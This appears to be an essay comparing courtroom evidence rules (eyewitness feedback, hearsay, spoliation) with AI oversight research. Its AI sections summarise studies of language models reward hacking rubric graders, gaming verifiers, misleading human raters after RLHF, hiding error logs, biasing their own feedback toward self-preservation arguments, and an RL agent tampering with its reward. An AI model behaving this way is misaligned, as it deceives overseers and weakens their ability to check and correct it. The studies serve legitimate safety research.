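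Kozinski treated publication as the next best sign. The experts had published nothing on Bendectin in more than a decade of litigation, although one of them had written 125 papers on other subjects. But publication is easier to arrange than a research record that predates the dispute. A company facing lawsuits can pay for studies and submit only the favourable ones to journals. Reviewers can check the methods of those studies but may never learn about the unfavourable ones. In *Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker* (2008), the US Supreme Court declined to rely on mock-jury experiments because Exxon had partly funded them.

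Asking about dates also has drawbacks. A company that expects a lawsuit can start its research early, and an honest scientist may have had no reason to study a drug until lawsuits drew attention to it. The 1995 ruling allowed for such scientists, who could explain exactly how they had reached their conclusions and point to an outside source that supported their method. The court would have given most of the children's experts a chance to do this, but their evidence failed for another reason. The children had to show that Bendectin had probably caused their own defects, which statistically meant that it had more than doubled the risk, and these experts did not claim that.

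The ruling also exempted fields such as fingerprint analysis and DNA testing, because courts are among their main users. This exemption is hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument. A technique developed for courts in general may be less biased than a study commissioned for one lawsuit, but police and prosecutors also have a stake in the results.

### When does a sign stop being informative?

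In all these cases, the sign was informative only while nobody with a stake in the outcome was producing it for the court. A piece of evidence supports a claim to the extent that it turns up more often when the claim is true than when it is false. Statisticians express this as a ratio:

P(evidence | claim is true) / P(evidence | claim is false)

Suppose that 20% of guilty suspects confess without pressure, compared with 0.1% of innocent ones. A guilty suspect is then 200 times as likely to confess as an innocent one, so a confession is strong evidence of guilt. If torture makes 90% of both groups confess, that ratio falls to 1 and a confession is worthless as evidence, although the words in the court's file might be identical.

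The ratio also explains why some evidence is still worth trusting when an interested party worked to produce it. Officials wanted the prisoner to lead them to the dagger, but usually only someone who knew about the crime could have led them there. Frank was therefore right not to reject every record that someone makes with a lawsuit in mind. The value of evidence depends on whether the party could have produced it just as easily if its claim were false.

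A developer who tests an automatic checker before training has the same problem as a court that trusts business records because they were accurate before companies began writing them for trials. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of automatic checkers for robots, points out that developers usually measure a checker on behaviour that nobody has optimised to satisfy it. The result overstates how useful the checker will be once a robot trains against it. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes how a language model's average reward can rise while its performance on the real task falls, as the model produces more of the wrong answers that the checker accepts.

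### Training against a checklist

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured this in language models trained to answer medical and science questions. Each question came with a checklist of what a good answer should contain. A second model graded the answers against the checklist, and its grades were the reward. Three stronger models from different companies graded the same answers against the same checklists, but their grades were not used in training.

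Before training, the cheaper of two graders in the main experiments agreed with the majority of three stronger models on 83% of the medical criteria and 76% of the science criteria. During training, this grader began to give credit for criteria it had not credited before. The share of these new credits that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Often the answer had met only part of a criterion, or had discussed the right topic without making the required point.

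Some of this increase could occur even if the model were not exploiting the grader, because the grader's random mistakes will make up a larger share of the new credits as real improvements run out. But Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the medical model on a separate set of health questions. Its score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the reward from the cheap grader kept rising. Random mistakes would not explain why the answers got worse.

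A stronger grader helped a great deal. The share of wrong new credits stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. But the answers still got worse in ways the checklists missed. The three judging models preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the checklists, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much wordier. About 90% of the checklists' weight rewarded answers for including something, and very little penalised errors.

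This second problem is more like *Seibert* than like forgery. Hanrahan did read the warnings and Seibert did sign the form, so checking the paperwork more carefully would not have helped. Similarly, a better grader can't fix a checklist that leaves out accuracy.

The judges in this study were AI models, which may share blind spots, and the researchers trained only one model in each condition. Other experiments have found similar behaviour where the right answer is clearer. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026), models had to work out a general rule from examples, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". Some models that had trained against automatic checkers instead listed the answer for each train, which passed the check without giving a rule. The researchers did not find this shortcut in models without such training. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a coding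 model that, by the end of training with a lax grader, gamed its tests about 80% of the time.

One response is to stop training before the damage outweighs the gains, but a developer can't tell when to stop from a weak grader's reward. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no outside judges. They have the model write answers with the checklist in view, then measure how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without it. This gap shrinks as the model learns what the checklist requires. With the weak grader, the gap stopped shrinking around when the stronger models' scores peaked, while the training reward kept rising almost to the end. A developer can use the signal to tell when a model has stopped learning to satisfy the checklist, but not whether the checklist itself leaves out something important.

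## What if tampering also alters the signs of reliability?

A court that suspects tampering can look for other signs that the evidence is reliable, and admit the evidence if it finds them. This works only if the tampering did not also change those signs. American courts apply such a test to eyewitnesses, and psychologists have found that one common kind of tampering makes a witness seem more reliable on that test.

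### One photograph

In May 1970 Jimmy Glover, an undercover police officer in Connecticut, bought heroin from a man at an apartment door. Minutes later he described the seller to two colleagues. One of them, D'Onofrio, thought the description fitted a man named Brathwaite and left a police photograph of him at Glover's office. Two days after the sale, while alone, Glover looked at the photograph and identified Brathwaite as the seller.

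D'Onofrio could have mixed the photograph with pictures of similar men. A witness who is shown a single photograph can tell whom the police suspect. The state conceded that the procedure was suggestive and unnecessary, but in *Manson v. Brathwaite* (1977) the US Supreme Court allowed the identification. The Court refused to exclude every identification that followed needless suggestion, because that would keep some reliable evidence from juries. It told judges to weigh five factors against "the corrupting effect of the suggestive identification itself".

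| Factor | Main source of the information | What the Court found in Glover's case |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunity to see the criminal | **The witness's own report** | He testified that he stood within two feet of the seller for two to three minutes |
| Degree of attention | **The witness's own report** | He was a trained officer who knew he would have to find the seller again |
| Accuracy of the earlier description | What the witness told police before the identification | He gave the seller's race, height, build, hair, cheekbones and clothes |
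| Certainty | **The witness's own report** | He testified that there was "no question whatsoever" |
| Time between crime and identification | The calendar | Two days |

Judges sometimes have other evidence about the first two factors, such as Glover's training, but they often depend on what the witness remembers. Justice Marshall, dissenting, estimated from the same testimony that the face-to-face transaction might have lasted only 15 or 20 seconds.

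The certainty factor refers to the certainty that the witness showed "at the confrontation", which here means when Glover looked at the photograph. The Court departed from that wording and quoted what he said at the trial, eight months after the sale. By then the state was prosecuting Brathwaite, so Glover had good reason to think he had picked the right man. Marshall called certainty "worthless" as a sign of accuracy.

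The description came before the photograph, so the photograph couldn't have influenced it. But D'Onofrio chose Brathwaite because Brathwaite fitted the description. Anyone chosen that way would have fitted it, guilty or not, and the appeals court thought the description could have applied to hundreds of men in Hartford.

### "Good, you identified the suspect"

In 1998 the psychologists Gary Wells and Amy Bradfield tested how confirming a witness's identification affects the witness's own report. They showed people a security video of a gunman and asked them to pick him out from a set of photographs. His photograph was not included, so all 352 witnesses picked the wrong person. The experimenters told some witnesses that they had identified the suspect, told others that the suspect was someone else, and told the rest nothing. Then they asked all the witnesses about the video and their choice.

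Witnesses who were told they were right remembered being more certain when they chose, having a better view of the gunman, and paying closer attention to him. But everyone had watched the same video, and the feedback came after it ended, so the feedback could only have changed what witnesses said about their view and attention.

Later experiments have repeatedly found the same effect. In *Memory distortion in eyewitnesses*, Douglass and Steblay (2006) combined the early studies and found large effects on certainty, quality of view and attention, and smaller ones on more factual questions, such as how long the culprit was in sight. In *The Eyewitness Post-Identification Feedback Effect 15 Years Later*, Steblay, Wells and Douglass (2014) again found large effects among 7,000 participants from North America, Europe and Australia. The pooled increase was 0.58 standard deviations for quality of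 view and 0.48 for attention.

Suppose a judge accepts that a witness had a good view if the witness rates it above some level, and that 20% of mistaken witnesses would give such a rating without feedback. If the ratings follow a bell curve and feedback raises them by 0.58 standard deviations, that share doubles to about 40%.

Smalarz and Wells found in 2014 that people who evaluated witnesses' testimony were worse at telling accurate witnesses from mistaken ones when the witnesses had received confirming feedback. The feedback therefore does more harm than it would if it left the difference between the two groups unchanged.

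The same questions can be useful before feedback. *Postidentification Feedback Affects Real Eyewitnesses* describes a study of 134 witnesses to real crimes who viewed lineups in the United Kingdom. Before learning whom they had picked, witnesses who had picked the suspect answered several questions differently from those who had picked a filler, a person in the lineup whom the police do not suspect. The suspect may be innocent, but picking a filler is always a mistake, so the answers probably contained information about accuracy.

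### How suggestion helps an identification pass

Wells and Quinlivan argued in 2009 that these findings undermine the *Manson* test. Three of its five factors rely on the witness's own report, and suggestion can inflate all three. A judge who finds that the police used a suggestive procedure then considers the five factors. If the witness is confident and remembers a good view, the judge admits the identification, even though the suggestion helped produce that confidence and memory.

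This also weakens the Court's argument about police incentives. The Court expected police to avoid suggestion because judges might exclude the identification and jurors might give it less weight. But if suggestion makes witnesses more convincing, an officer who wants a conviction may gain by using it. An officer can also have this effect unintentionally, for example by saying a friendly "well done" to a nervous witness.

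Judges applying the *Manson* test are already supposed to consider the corrupting effect of suggestion, but to discount an inflated report they would have to know how certain the witness was before the feedback, and often nobody wrote that down. Asking witnesses whether the feedback influenced them doesn't help either. In the 1998 experiments, those who denied it showed as large an effect as those who admitted it.

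The experiments don't show how much suggestion affected Glover. They tested explicit confirmation after a choice, whereas D'Onofrio left a photograph and was not there when Glover looked at it.

### New Jersey changes the test

In *State v. Henderson* (2011), the New Jersey Supreme Court reviewed this research and decided that the *Manson* test did not measure reliability well or do enough to deter suggestive procedures. An Oregon court reached a similar conclusion a year later, observing that feedback can "increase the appearance of reliability without increasing reliability itself".

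Under *Henderson*, a defendant who has some evidence of suggestion can get a hearing before trial, where the judge considers a much longer list of influences on memory. Officers should record the witness's confidence in the witness's own words right after the identification, before any feedback. Psychologists also recommend that the officer running the lineup not know which person is the suspect, so that the officer can't confirm the witness's choice.

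The defendant still has to prove a very substantial likelihood of misidentification to keep the evidence out, so juries hear many doubtful identifications. For these cases, New Jersey wrote a detailed instruction that tells jurors what can make an eyewitness unreliable. Papailiou, Yokum and Robertson tested it in their 2015 paper, *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity*. Mock jurors who heard the instruction convicted less often, but they were no better at telling strong identifications from weak ones.

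This may partly be because jurors learn from a general warning that confidence can be inflated, but not whether this witness's confidence was. A record of the witness's confidence before the feedback would help them judge that. Hagen and Yang (2016) propose another remedy, arguing that the Constitution entitles defendants in eyewitness cases to qualified psychological experts.

In 2025 *Manson* was still the federal test, but it only sets a minimum. As Marshall pointed out, state courts may give defendants more protection under their own constitutions. Connecticut, where Brathwaite's case began, did so in *State v. Harris* (2018) and adopted an approach close to New Jersey's.

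### When the rater sees only part of the work

A person who rates an AI agent's work is in some ways like a witness to it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies raters who see only part of what an agent did. In one example, an assistant installs software and the user sees a log of the results. If an installation fails, the assistant can discard the error message before it reaches the log. The user then sees nothing about that installation and has to guess whether the assistant skipped it or tried, failed and hid the error.

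In their model, the rater judges the work by its average value over everything that might have happened, given what the rater saw:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o) · G(s′)

Here s is what the agent did, o is what the rater saw, and B(s′ | o) is the probability the rater assigns to each possible version of events s′. G is the true value of a version of events. Training on the ratings teaches the agent to maximise G_obs, which can differ from G.

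Suppose a skipped installation is worth 0, a visible failure −5, and a hidden failure −6 because the user will have trouble finding the fault. If the rater thinks there is a 20% chance that silence means a hidden failure, silence scores −1.2. Hiding the error therefore raises the assistant's score from −5 to −1.2, while lowering the true value of the result from −5 to −6. Hiding raises the score as long as the rater puts the chance of a hidden failure below five in six.

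Lang and colleagues call this "deceptive inflation". Compared with the best possible agent, the trained agent gets a higher score from the rater and also makes the rater overestimate its work by more on average. In the example, the rater overestimates the work by 4.8, the difference between −1.2 and −6.

More suspicious raters can cause the opposite problem. If a user assumes that a silent assistant did nothing, the assistant may learn to print long logs that the user would rather not read. Lang and colleagues call this "overjustification", which means accepting worse results to reduce how much the rater underestimates them. They prove that an agent that looks best to the rater but isn't must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, provided the truly best agent doesn't look equally good. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater and that the rater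 chooses according to the model. Real users often see even less than the user in this example, since many rate a chatbot's answer without seeing the web pages it used.

### Could developers correct for what raters believed?

A mistaken rating might still be useful if the developer knew what the rater believed. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) gives the example of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Raters watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. Standard training rewards the robot for holding its hand there. Lang and Forré would instead credit the approval to what the raters thought they saw, so the robot would learn that people want it to grasp the ball.

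They describe behaviour as a set of features, such as "grasps the ball". Each feature contributes the strength of the rater's belief that it is present, multiplied by how much the rater values it, and the rating is the sum of these contributions. If the developer knows the beliefs, each rating is an equation in which only the values are unknown. With ratings made under enough different beliefs, the developer can solve for the values.

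Without enough variety, the equations have more than one solution. Suppose raters always believe an answer is as accurate as it is confident. Their ratings reveal the combined value they place on confidence and accuracy, but no number of ratings can separate the two. Lang and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in the software example. They trained simulated assistants with full knowledge of the rater's beliefs. In three of four settings the assistant learned the best behaviour, though they attributed one of these successes to luck. In the fourth it still hid its errors, because the ratings fitted more than one set of values.

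A developer also has to find out what the raters believed. Lang and Forré suggest that large pretrained models could supply features rich enough that the developer would not need to know those beliefs exactly, but they have not tested the idea.

Asking raters about their choices afterwards can go wrong in much the same way as asking an eyewitness. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people compare pairs of AI answers and explain their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page secretly swapped in the rejected answer and labelled it as the one they had chosen. The participants noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

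One person chose an answer explaining that Lucifer is called the morning star because of the planet Venus. After the swap, they praised the rejected answer for being "specific and accurate" in calling Lucifer the brightest object in the sky after the moon and sun. Other explanations still matched the original choice, even though the person had not reported a swap. Explanations after undetected swaps were similar to genuine ones in length and writing time, so neither measure would have distinguished them.

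Wu also told fifteen AI judges that they had preferred the answer they had rejected. Nine of them almost never accepted this while their earlier choice and reasons were still in the conversation. When Wu kept only the choice, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, although six models still rejected nearly every false claim. An early record therefore protected some judges against false claims about their choice, but not against open pressure to change their minds, under which the typical model gave up its original choice 91.4% of the time.

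### Raters who worked as hard and got worse

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training from feedback makes wrong answers harder to catch. They used two small models, now well out of date. They trained one to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, using reward models based on human judgements. They trained the other to write programs, rewarding it for passing two simple tests chosen to imitate how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

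They then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge the outputs, without telling them which came from the trained models. The readers had three minutes for each answer, and the programmers had ten. The researchers already had the correct answers and a much larger set of tests.

| Task and reward | Raters' overall error rate, before and after training | Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before and after training |
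|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, reward model built for the task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading questions, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Raters approved of the trained models' work 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points more often, but the work was hardly any more correct. On one reading test, raters did worse than chance. The right-hand column includes only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so differences in question difficulty can't explain the change.

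The raters did not take less care. The readers used their full three minutes in both cases. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests. Readers also became fully confident in more wrong answers. A developer who kept only ratings from confident people who took their time would have kept many of these mistakes, much as a judge applying *Manson* admits testimony from a mistaken witness who claims certainty and close attention.

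The training also made the raters' own tests less reliable. Wrong programs from the original model usually failed the first test a rater wrote. Some wrong programs from the trained model passed every test the rater wrote, even though the model had never seen those tests. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, so raters depended on tests even more.

### When the model writes both options

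The raters in these experiments misjudged the work, but a model's habits can also corrupt feedback when every rating is correct. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a model to write two kinds of answer whenever a question contained the words "can you". The good answers mentioned "AI", often for no reason, and the worse ones did not.

The researchers took four answers to each of 5,120 questions and had another model, GPT-4.1, rank them for helpfulness and harmlessness. They then paired the best answer with the worst. Only the better answer mentioned AI in 41.21% of the pairs, and only the worse one did in 0.12%. When people did the ranking, the figures were 36.05% and 1.31%.

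Each comparison recorded which answer was better, but not why. A reward model trained on the comparisons therefore learned to give higher scores for both quality and the word "AI". After reinforcement learning, the share of answers that mentioned AI rose from 19.4% to nearly 100%.

When GPT-4.1 compared pairs of answers with similar content, it preferred the one without the word "AI" 79.4% of the time, but the reward model trained on its rankings preferred the one with "AI" 76.9% of the time. The problem was the selection of answers GPT-4.1 had to rank. The model being judged supplied all of them, much as D'Onofrio supplied the only photograph.

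The same method amplified sexism, promotion of Coca-Cola and arguments for the model's own preservation. It also worked without the trigger words. When good and bad answers mentioned AI equally often, the habit of mentioning it carried no advantage and did not spread. Even a slight advantage was enough to spread it.

Hahm and colleagues tried several remedies. Retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons slowed the spread of the habit by the fifth round, but the answers also improved more slowly. Two reward models designed to ignore irrelevant features had the same drawback. The researchers' own detector found a difference between the two kinds of answer, but its false positive rate was 56%.

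The researchers built the habit into the model deliberately, and they leave open whether ordinary training produces anything similar. The experiment is good evidence that a rule admitting only honest, well-judged comparisons can still let a bias through, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

### Recording the signs first

A check on reliability survives tampering only if somebody records its inputs before the interested party can affect them. A witness's certainty at trial doesn't meet this condition, but their certainty at the lineup does if an officer who doesn't know which person is the suspect writes it down before anyone comments on the witness's choice.

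A rater's confidence in a particular answer is harder to protect. The rater forms it by reading the agent's answer, so it can't be recorded before the agent has a chance to influence it. The agent can't change the rater's past score on test questions, if the agent didn't write the answers in the test. The assistant's error messages are easier to protect if the computer saves a copy where the assistant can't change it.

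The correct answers and the larger set of tests that Wen and colleagues had were records of this kind. Other people had written them before the models produced anything. When Wen and colleagues trained models against these records instead of the imitation of human judgement, the models became more correct, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

The timing has to apply to everything the check uses. Hahm and colleagues also selected answers with four outside reward models, built without any contact with the tampering model. In matched pairs, all four scored answers that did not mention AI higher. Selecting with them still spread the habit of mentioning AI, because the tampering model had written the answers they chose from. To test how a judge scores the habit itself, a developer needs pairs of answers that have been independently matched for quality. Decoupled approval, a training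 procedure, separates the agent from its feedback in a different way, by asking for feedback on one action while the agent takes another.

Recording one sign of reliability before tampering also does not protect the others. In their second experiment, Wells and Bradfield asked some witnesses how certain they were before giving them feedback. The feedback affected those witnesses less, but it still had large effects on some of their other answers.

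## Can a procedure or a penalty replace a test of reliability?

The New Jersey court responded to doubts about eyewitnesses with a better test of reliability. The US Supreme Court went further in criminal cases by forbidding judges to rely on their own assessment of some statements and requiring that the defendant have a chance to question whoever made them. Other legal rules don't assess reliability but try to remove what a party would gain by tampering. AI researchers have tried versions of the last two approaches.

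### From reliability to cross-examination

The Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution gives criminal defendants the right "to be confronted with the witnesses against" them. Read strictly, this Confrontation Clause would stop prosecutors from using hearsay. In *Ohio v. Roberts* (1980), the Supreme Court allowed prosecutors to use an unavailable witness's earlier statement if it had "adequate indicia of reliability". A statement met this test if it fell under a "firmly rooted" hearsay exception, or if the judge found particular reasons to trust it.

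A stabbing case in Washington State showed that this test settled little. In August 1999 Michael Crawford stabbed Kenneth Lee, who had allegedly tried to rape Crawford's wife, Sylvia. Crawford claimed self-defence and told police he thought Lee had pulled something out first. Sylvia had been there, and her account in a taped police interview could be taken to mean that Lee reached for something only after Crawford stabbed him. State law generally barred one spouse from testifying without the other's consent, so Sylvia did not testify and the prosecution played the tape.

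Three courts applied *Roberts* to the tape. The trial judge trusted it because Sylvia was an eyewitness describing recent events to a neutral police officer. An appeals court considered nine factors and did not trust it, partly because she had admitted shutting her eyes during the stabbing. The state's highest court then trusted it. Neither spouse had clearly said that Lee had a weapon in his hand, and the court treated their shared vagueness on this most important point as a sign of reliability.

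The Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Crawford v. Washington* (2004) and abandoned the *Roberts* test for statements it called "testimonial". Justice Scalia wrote for seven of the nine justices that the Clause requires courts to assess reliability by cross-examination. Prosecutors may use an absent witness's testimonial statement only if the witness is unavailable and the defendant had an earlier chance to cross-examine them.

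Scalia's main argument was historical. At Raleigh's trial in 1603, the prosecution defended Lord Cobham's confession with the kind of reasons a court might give under *Roberts*: Cobham had incriminated himself, had not spoken in the heat of passion, and had received no promise of a pardon. Scalia thought it implausible that the framers of the Sixth Amendment objected only to how the judges had weighed these points.

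He also argued that the factors did not constrain judges. One court had trusted a statement because it was detailed, and another because the relevant part was fleeting. Some judges considered a statement more reliable because the speaker was in custody, and others because the speaker was not. The Colorado Supreme Court had trusted one statement because it came immediately after the events and another because two years had passed. Each decision might be defensible on its own facts, but a factor that can count in either direction does little to limit the judge.

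Under *Roberts*, courts also admitted the evidence that most worried Scalia, suspected accomplices' statements to the police. An accomplice has an obvious reason to blame somebody else. In 1999 several justices thought it "highly unlikely" that such statements could pass the test, but a later study found that appellate courts had admitted them in 25 of 70 cases.

These are good reasons to distrust open-ended lists of factors, but they are not evidence that cross-examination works better. Scalia did not need such evidence, because he argued that the Constitution had already chosen cross-examination.

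### Which statements are testimonial?

The Court did not fully define "testimonial," but it said the term covers at least police interrogations and earlier testimony in court or before a grand jury. The Justice Department had urged the Court to confine the Clause to formal statements of this kind. The limit helps prosecutors, because the Court later held that the Clause does not apply to nontestimonial hearsay.

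Courts then had to use the definition of "testimonial" to settle most of what the reliability test had settled. In *Michigan v. Bryant* (2011), a dying man, Anthony Covington, had told police that Richard Bryant shot him. Justia's *Bryant v. Michigan and the Supreme Court's Failed Approach* (2011) describes how the Court decided that these words were not testimonial, so Bryant had no constitutional right to cross-examine Covington. The majority looked to the "primary purpose" of the conversation and said that hearsay rules designed to identify reliable statements would be relevant to determining it. In dissent, Scalia accused the majority of bringing back the reliability test from *Roberts*.

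Since 2015 courts have asked whether the primary purpose of a conversation was to create a substitute for trial testimony. Purpose can be as hard to establish as reliability was, and the people in a conversation may have different purposes. *The Modest Impact of the Modern Confrontation Clause* (Bellin and Bibb, 2023) describes an odd result. If a man tells a friend that he and the defendant committed a robbery, a court may admit the statement under the hearsay exception for statements against the speaker's interest, reasoning that he would have realised it could be used to prosecute him. The court then finds the statement non-testimonial because he would not have expected it to be used at a trial.

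New York's highest court used the primary-purpose test to admit a report against a defendant named Franklin, and in March 2025 the Court declined to hear his appeal. According to SCOTUSblog, Justice Alito agreed with that refusal but urged the Court to reconsider *Crawford* because newer research had cast doubt on its account of history. In his statement, which The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) reproduced, he called this area of law "unstable and badly in need of repair".

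### How much did *Crawford* change?

Bellin and Bibb collected rulings from June 2015 to the end of 2020, mostly from federal courts, with a sample from Texas. In 437 cases where defendants challenged out-of-court statements under the Confrontation Clause, courts found 33 violations. The courts treated 25 of those as harmless because the evidence would not have affected the verdict, and reversed only 8 convictions.

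In just one case, the Confrontation Clause excluded a statement that the ordinary hearsay rules allowed. Almost all the other violations involved statements that the trial judge should have excluded as hearsay anyway. Sklansky had already argued in *Hearsay's Last Hurrah* (2009) that *Crawford* tied the Constitution more closely to hearsay law, although many people praised the decision for separating the two.

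However, a survey of written rulings can't count evidence that prosecutors never offered. Bellin and Bibb expected most violations to involve accomplices' statements to the police, but found none that did. They think the most likely explanation is that prosecutors have stopped using these statements or that trial judges now exclude them. The count would also be low if everyone obeyed the rule, so it is compatible with Pardo's (2019) claim that *Crawford* had a significant effect on everyday criminal practice.

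Ortman (2021) argues in *Confrontation in the Age of Plea Bargaining* that calling the decision revolutionary overlooks how most convictions are obtained. Most come from guilty pleas, and a defendant who pleads guilty gives up the chance to cross-examine anyone at trial.

*Crawford* also changed which statements the Clause excludes. Under the *Roberts* test, a court could in principle keep out an unreliable remark to a friend but let in a chemist's sworn certificate. The Clause now excludes the certificate but not the remark, and it usually doesn't cover a text message, however doubtful the message is.

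### What can cross-examination detect?

A defence lawyer could have explored several weaknesses in Sylvia Crawford's police interview. She said that she had shut her eyes and was "in shock". Her release depended on how the investigation went. The answer that hurt her husband most came after a detective asked whether Lee had done anything "to fight back from this assault", which assumed that the assault had already begun. Questioning is well suited to problems like these, because a witness may willingly admit to a poor view or explain an ambiguous answer.

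Cross-examination is also harder for a witness to prepare for than a written test with a known list of factors, because the opposing lawyer chooses questions after hearing the witness's story and can follow up on the answers.

Fact-finders do use the information that questioning brings out, as readers did in Sevier's 2015 experiment. But Sevier supplied the damaging answers, so the experiment could not show how often a real lawyer would obtain one.

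The evidence is weaker for deliberate lies. A confident liar may repeat the lie, and Fisher noted that people detect lies little better than chance. Spottswood (2025) discusses the limits of confrontation as a way to detect lies and proposes improvements. Hostile questions can also damage true testimony. In a 2003 study, the psychologists Rachel Zajac and Harlene Hayne asked young children cross-examination-style questions about a visit to a police station. Many changed their earlier answers, including correct ones. Adults are harder to lead, but a witness who changes an answer under pressure was not necessarily lying before.

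### Debate between AI systems

In debate, an opponent questions an AI system's claims before a judge who knows less than either debater, and training rewards the winner. The hope is that a false answer has a weak point that the opponent can show to the judge, even if the judge could not have found it alone.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues tested whether debate helps judges answer questions about a story that only the debaters can read. Human judges answered 88% of questions correctly after a debate, compared with 60% without one. AI judges improved from 48% to 76%. A program checked the debaters' quotations against the story. Without that check, a debater could have invented a passage, and many disputes offer no such check.

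In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues found that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after consulting a single AI adviser. The study more closely tests how much debate helps judges who already have opinions.

A dishonest debater may still win by splitting a false claim into a long chain of plausible steps, so that even an honest opponent who knows something is wrong can't find the bad one. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras propose a version of debate in which one system divides a claim into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. They prove that an honest debater can win without much more computation than a dishonest one. The proof assumes, roughly, that the answer does not depend on tiny errors in those estimates.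 No form of debate helps much when both debaters and the judge share a mistake, which is a real possibility given how often Kohli's AI judges made the same errors.

### Taking away the gain from tampering

In *Crawford*, the Supreme Court kept the rule of forfeiture by wrongdoing, under which a defendant who wrongfully keeps a witness away loses the right to confront that witness. The Court accepted this rule on grounds of fairness, not as a way of measuring reliability. Federal Rule of Evidence 804(b)(6) creates a matching hearsay exception, which lets a court admit an absent person's statement against a party who wrongfully caused the absence and intended to stop that person from testifying.

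In *Giles v. California* (2008), the Supreme Court considered whether forfeiture requires intent. Dwayne Giles shot his former girlfriend, Brenda Avie, and claimed self-defence. Prosecutors used her statements to police about an earlier attack by him. The Court held that Giles had forfeited his right to confront her as a witness only if he killed her to stop her from testifying. Without that requirement, a judge would have to decide that Giles had wrongfully killed Avie before letting the jury hear evidence on the same question.

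Forfeiture removes only part of what a defendant gains by silencing a witness. It lets the court admit statements the witness has already made, so a defendant who kills her before she talks to anyone still benefits. A recording may also persuade a jury less than her live testimony would have.

Courts treat missing objects and documents in a similar way. In *Armory v. Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith's shop to be valued. The apprentice removed the stones and gave back the empty setting. The judge told the jury to value the jewel as one of the finest quality unless the goldsmith produced it and showed that it was not. Lawyers call this an adverse inference, because the jury assumes that the missing evidence would have hurt the party who withheld it.

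### When does destroying a document pay?

Suppose a company faces a $10 million claim and holds a damaging email. If the email is in evidence, the company has a 90% chance of losing, so its expected loss is $9 million. Without the email, the chance falls to 30% and the expected loss to $3 million. If the court finds out that the company destroyed the email, the jury draws an adverse inference that the email was damaging, and the chance of losing returns to 90%.

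If d is the chance of detection, the company's expected loss in millions after destroying the email is 3(1 − d) + 9d, or 3 + 6d. This is less than 9 unless detection is certain, so the company still gains by destroying the email if the inference only puts the jury back where it would have been. To remove the gain, the court has to add a penalty of at least 6(1 − d)/d million.

| Chance of detection | Expected loss after destroying the email, with an adverse inference only | Extra penalty needed to remove the gain |
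|---|---|---|
| 10% | $3.6 million | $54 million |
| 25% | $4.5 million | $18 million |
| 50% | $6.0 million | $6 million |
| 90% | $8.4 million | $0.67 million |

The goldsmith in *Armory* was certain to be caught, because the boy was holding an empty setting. The judge also applied a harsher presumption than the one in this example, by assuming the best possible jewel. If a similar presumption made the company certain to lose, destroying the email would no longer reduce its expected loss once the chance of detection passed about 86%. For a company whose email was only mildly damaging, with an expected loss of $4 million, the threshold would be about 14%. Assuming the worst therefore deters parties with little to hide at a much lower chance of detection than it deters those with a great deal to hide.

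Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, as revised in 2015, limits the inference for electronic records in American federal courts. A court may tell jurors to presume that lost records were unfavourable only if the party intended to deprive its opponent of them. The drafters reasoned that carelessly lost records might have helped either side, and they wanted companies to stop keeping every record for fear of being penalised. But requiring proof of intent makes deliberate destruction harder to punish. If opponents discover half of all destroyed emails and can prove intent in half of those cases, the effective chance of detection is 25%, and the penalty needed in the example rises from $6 million to $18 million.

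Another difficulty, which the legal scholar Chris Sanchirico pointed out in *Detection Avoidance* (2006), is that a penalty for hiding evidence also gives people a reason to conceal that they hid it. He therefore argued that raising penalties is a relatively poor way to discourage hiding evidence. In the example, suppose the chance of detection is 50% and the penalty is $7 million. Destroying the email now has an expected cost of $9.5 million, which is more than the $9 million the company expects to lose if it keeps the email. But if the company can halve the chance of detection by spending $1 million on wiping its backups, the expected cost of destroying the email, including the wiping, falls to $7.25 million, which is less than the cost of keeping it. Sanchirico preferred measures that make concealment itself harder or more expensive.

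### An agent that learned to evade the penalty

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) found the same weakness in training. Agents collected apples in a simulated 3D world. The world stored each reward as the distance between two blocks, so an agent could change its observed reward by pushing the blocks. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent learned to do this and tampered in 78% of episodes.

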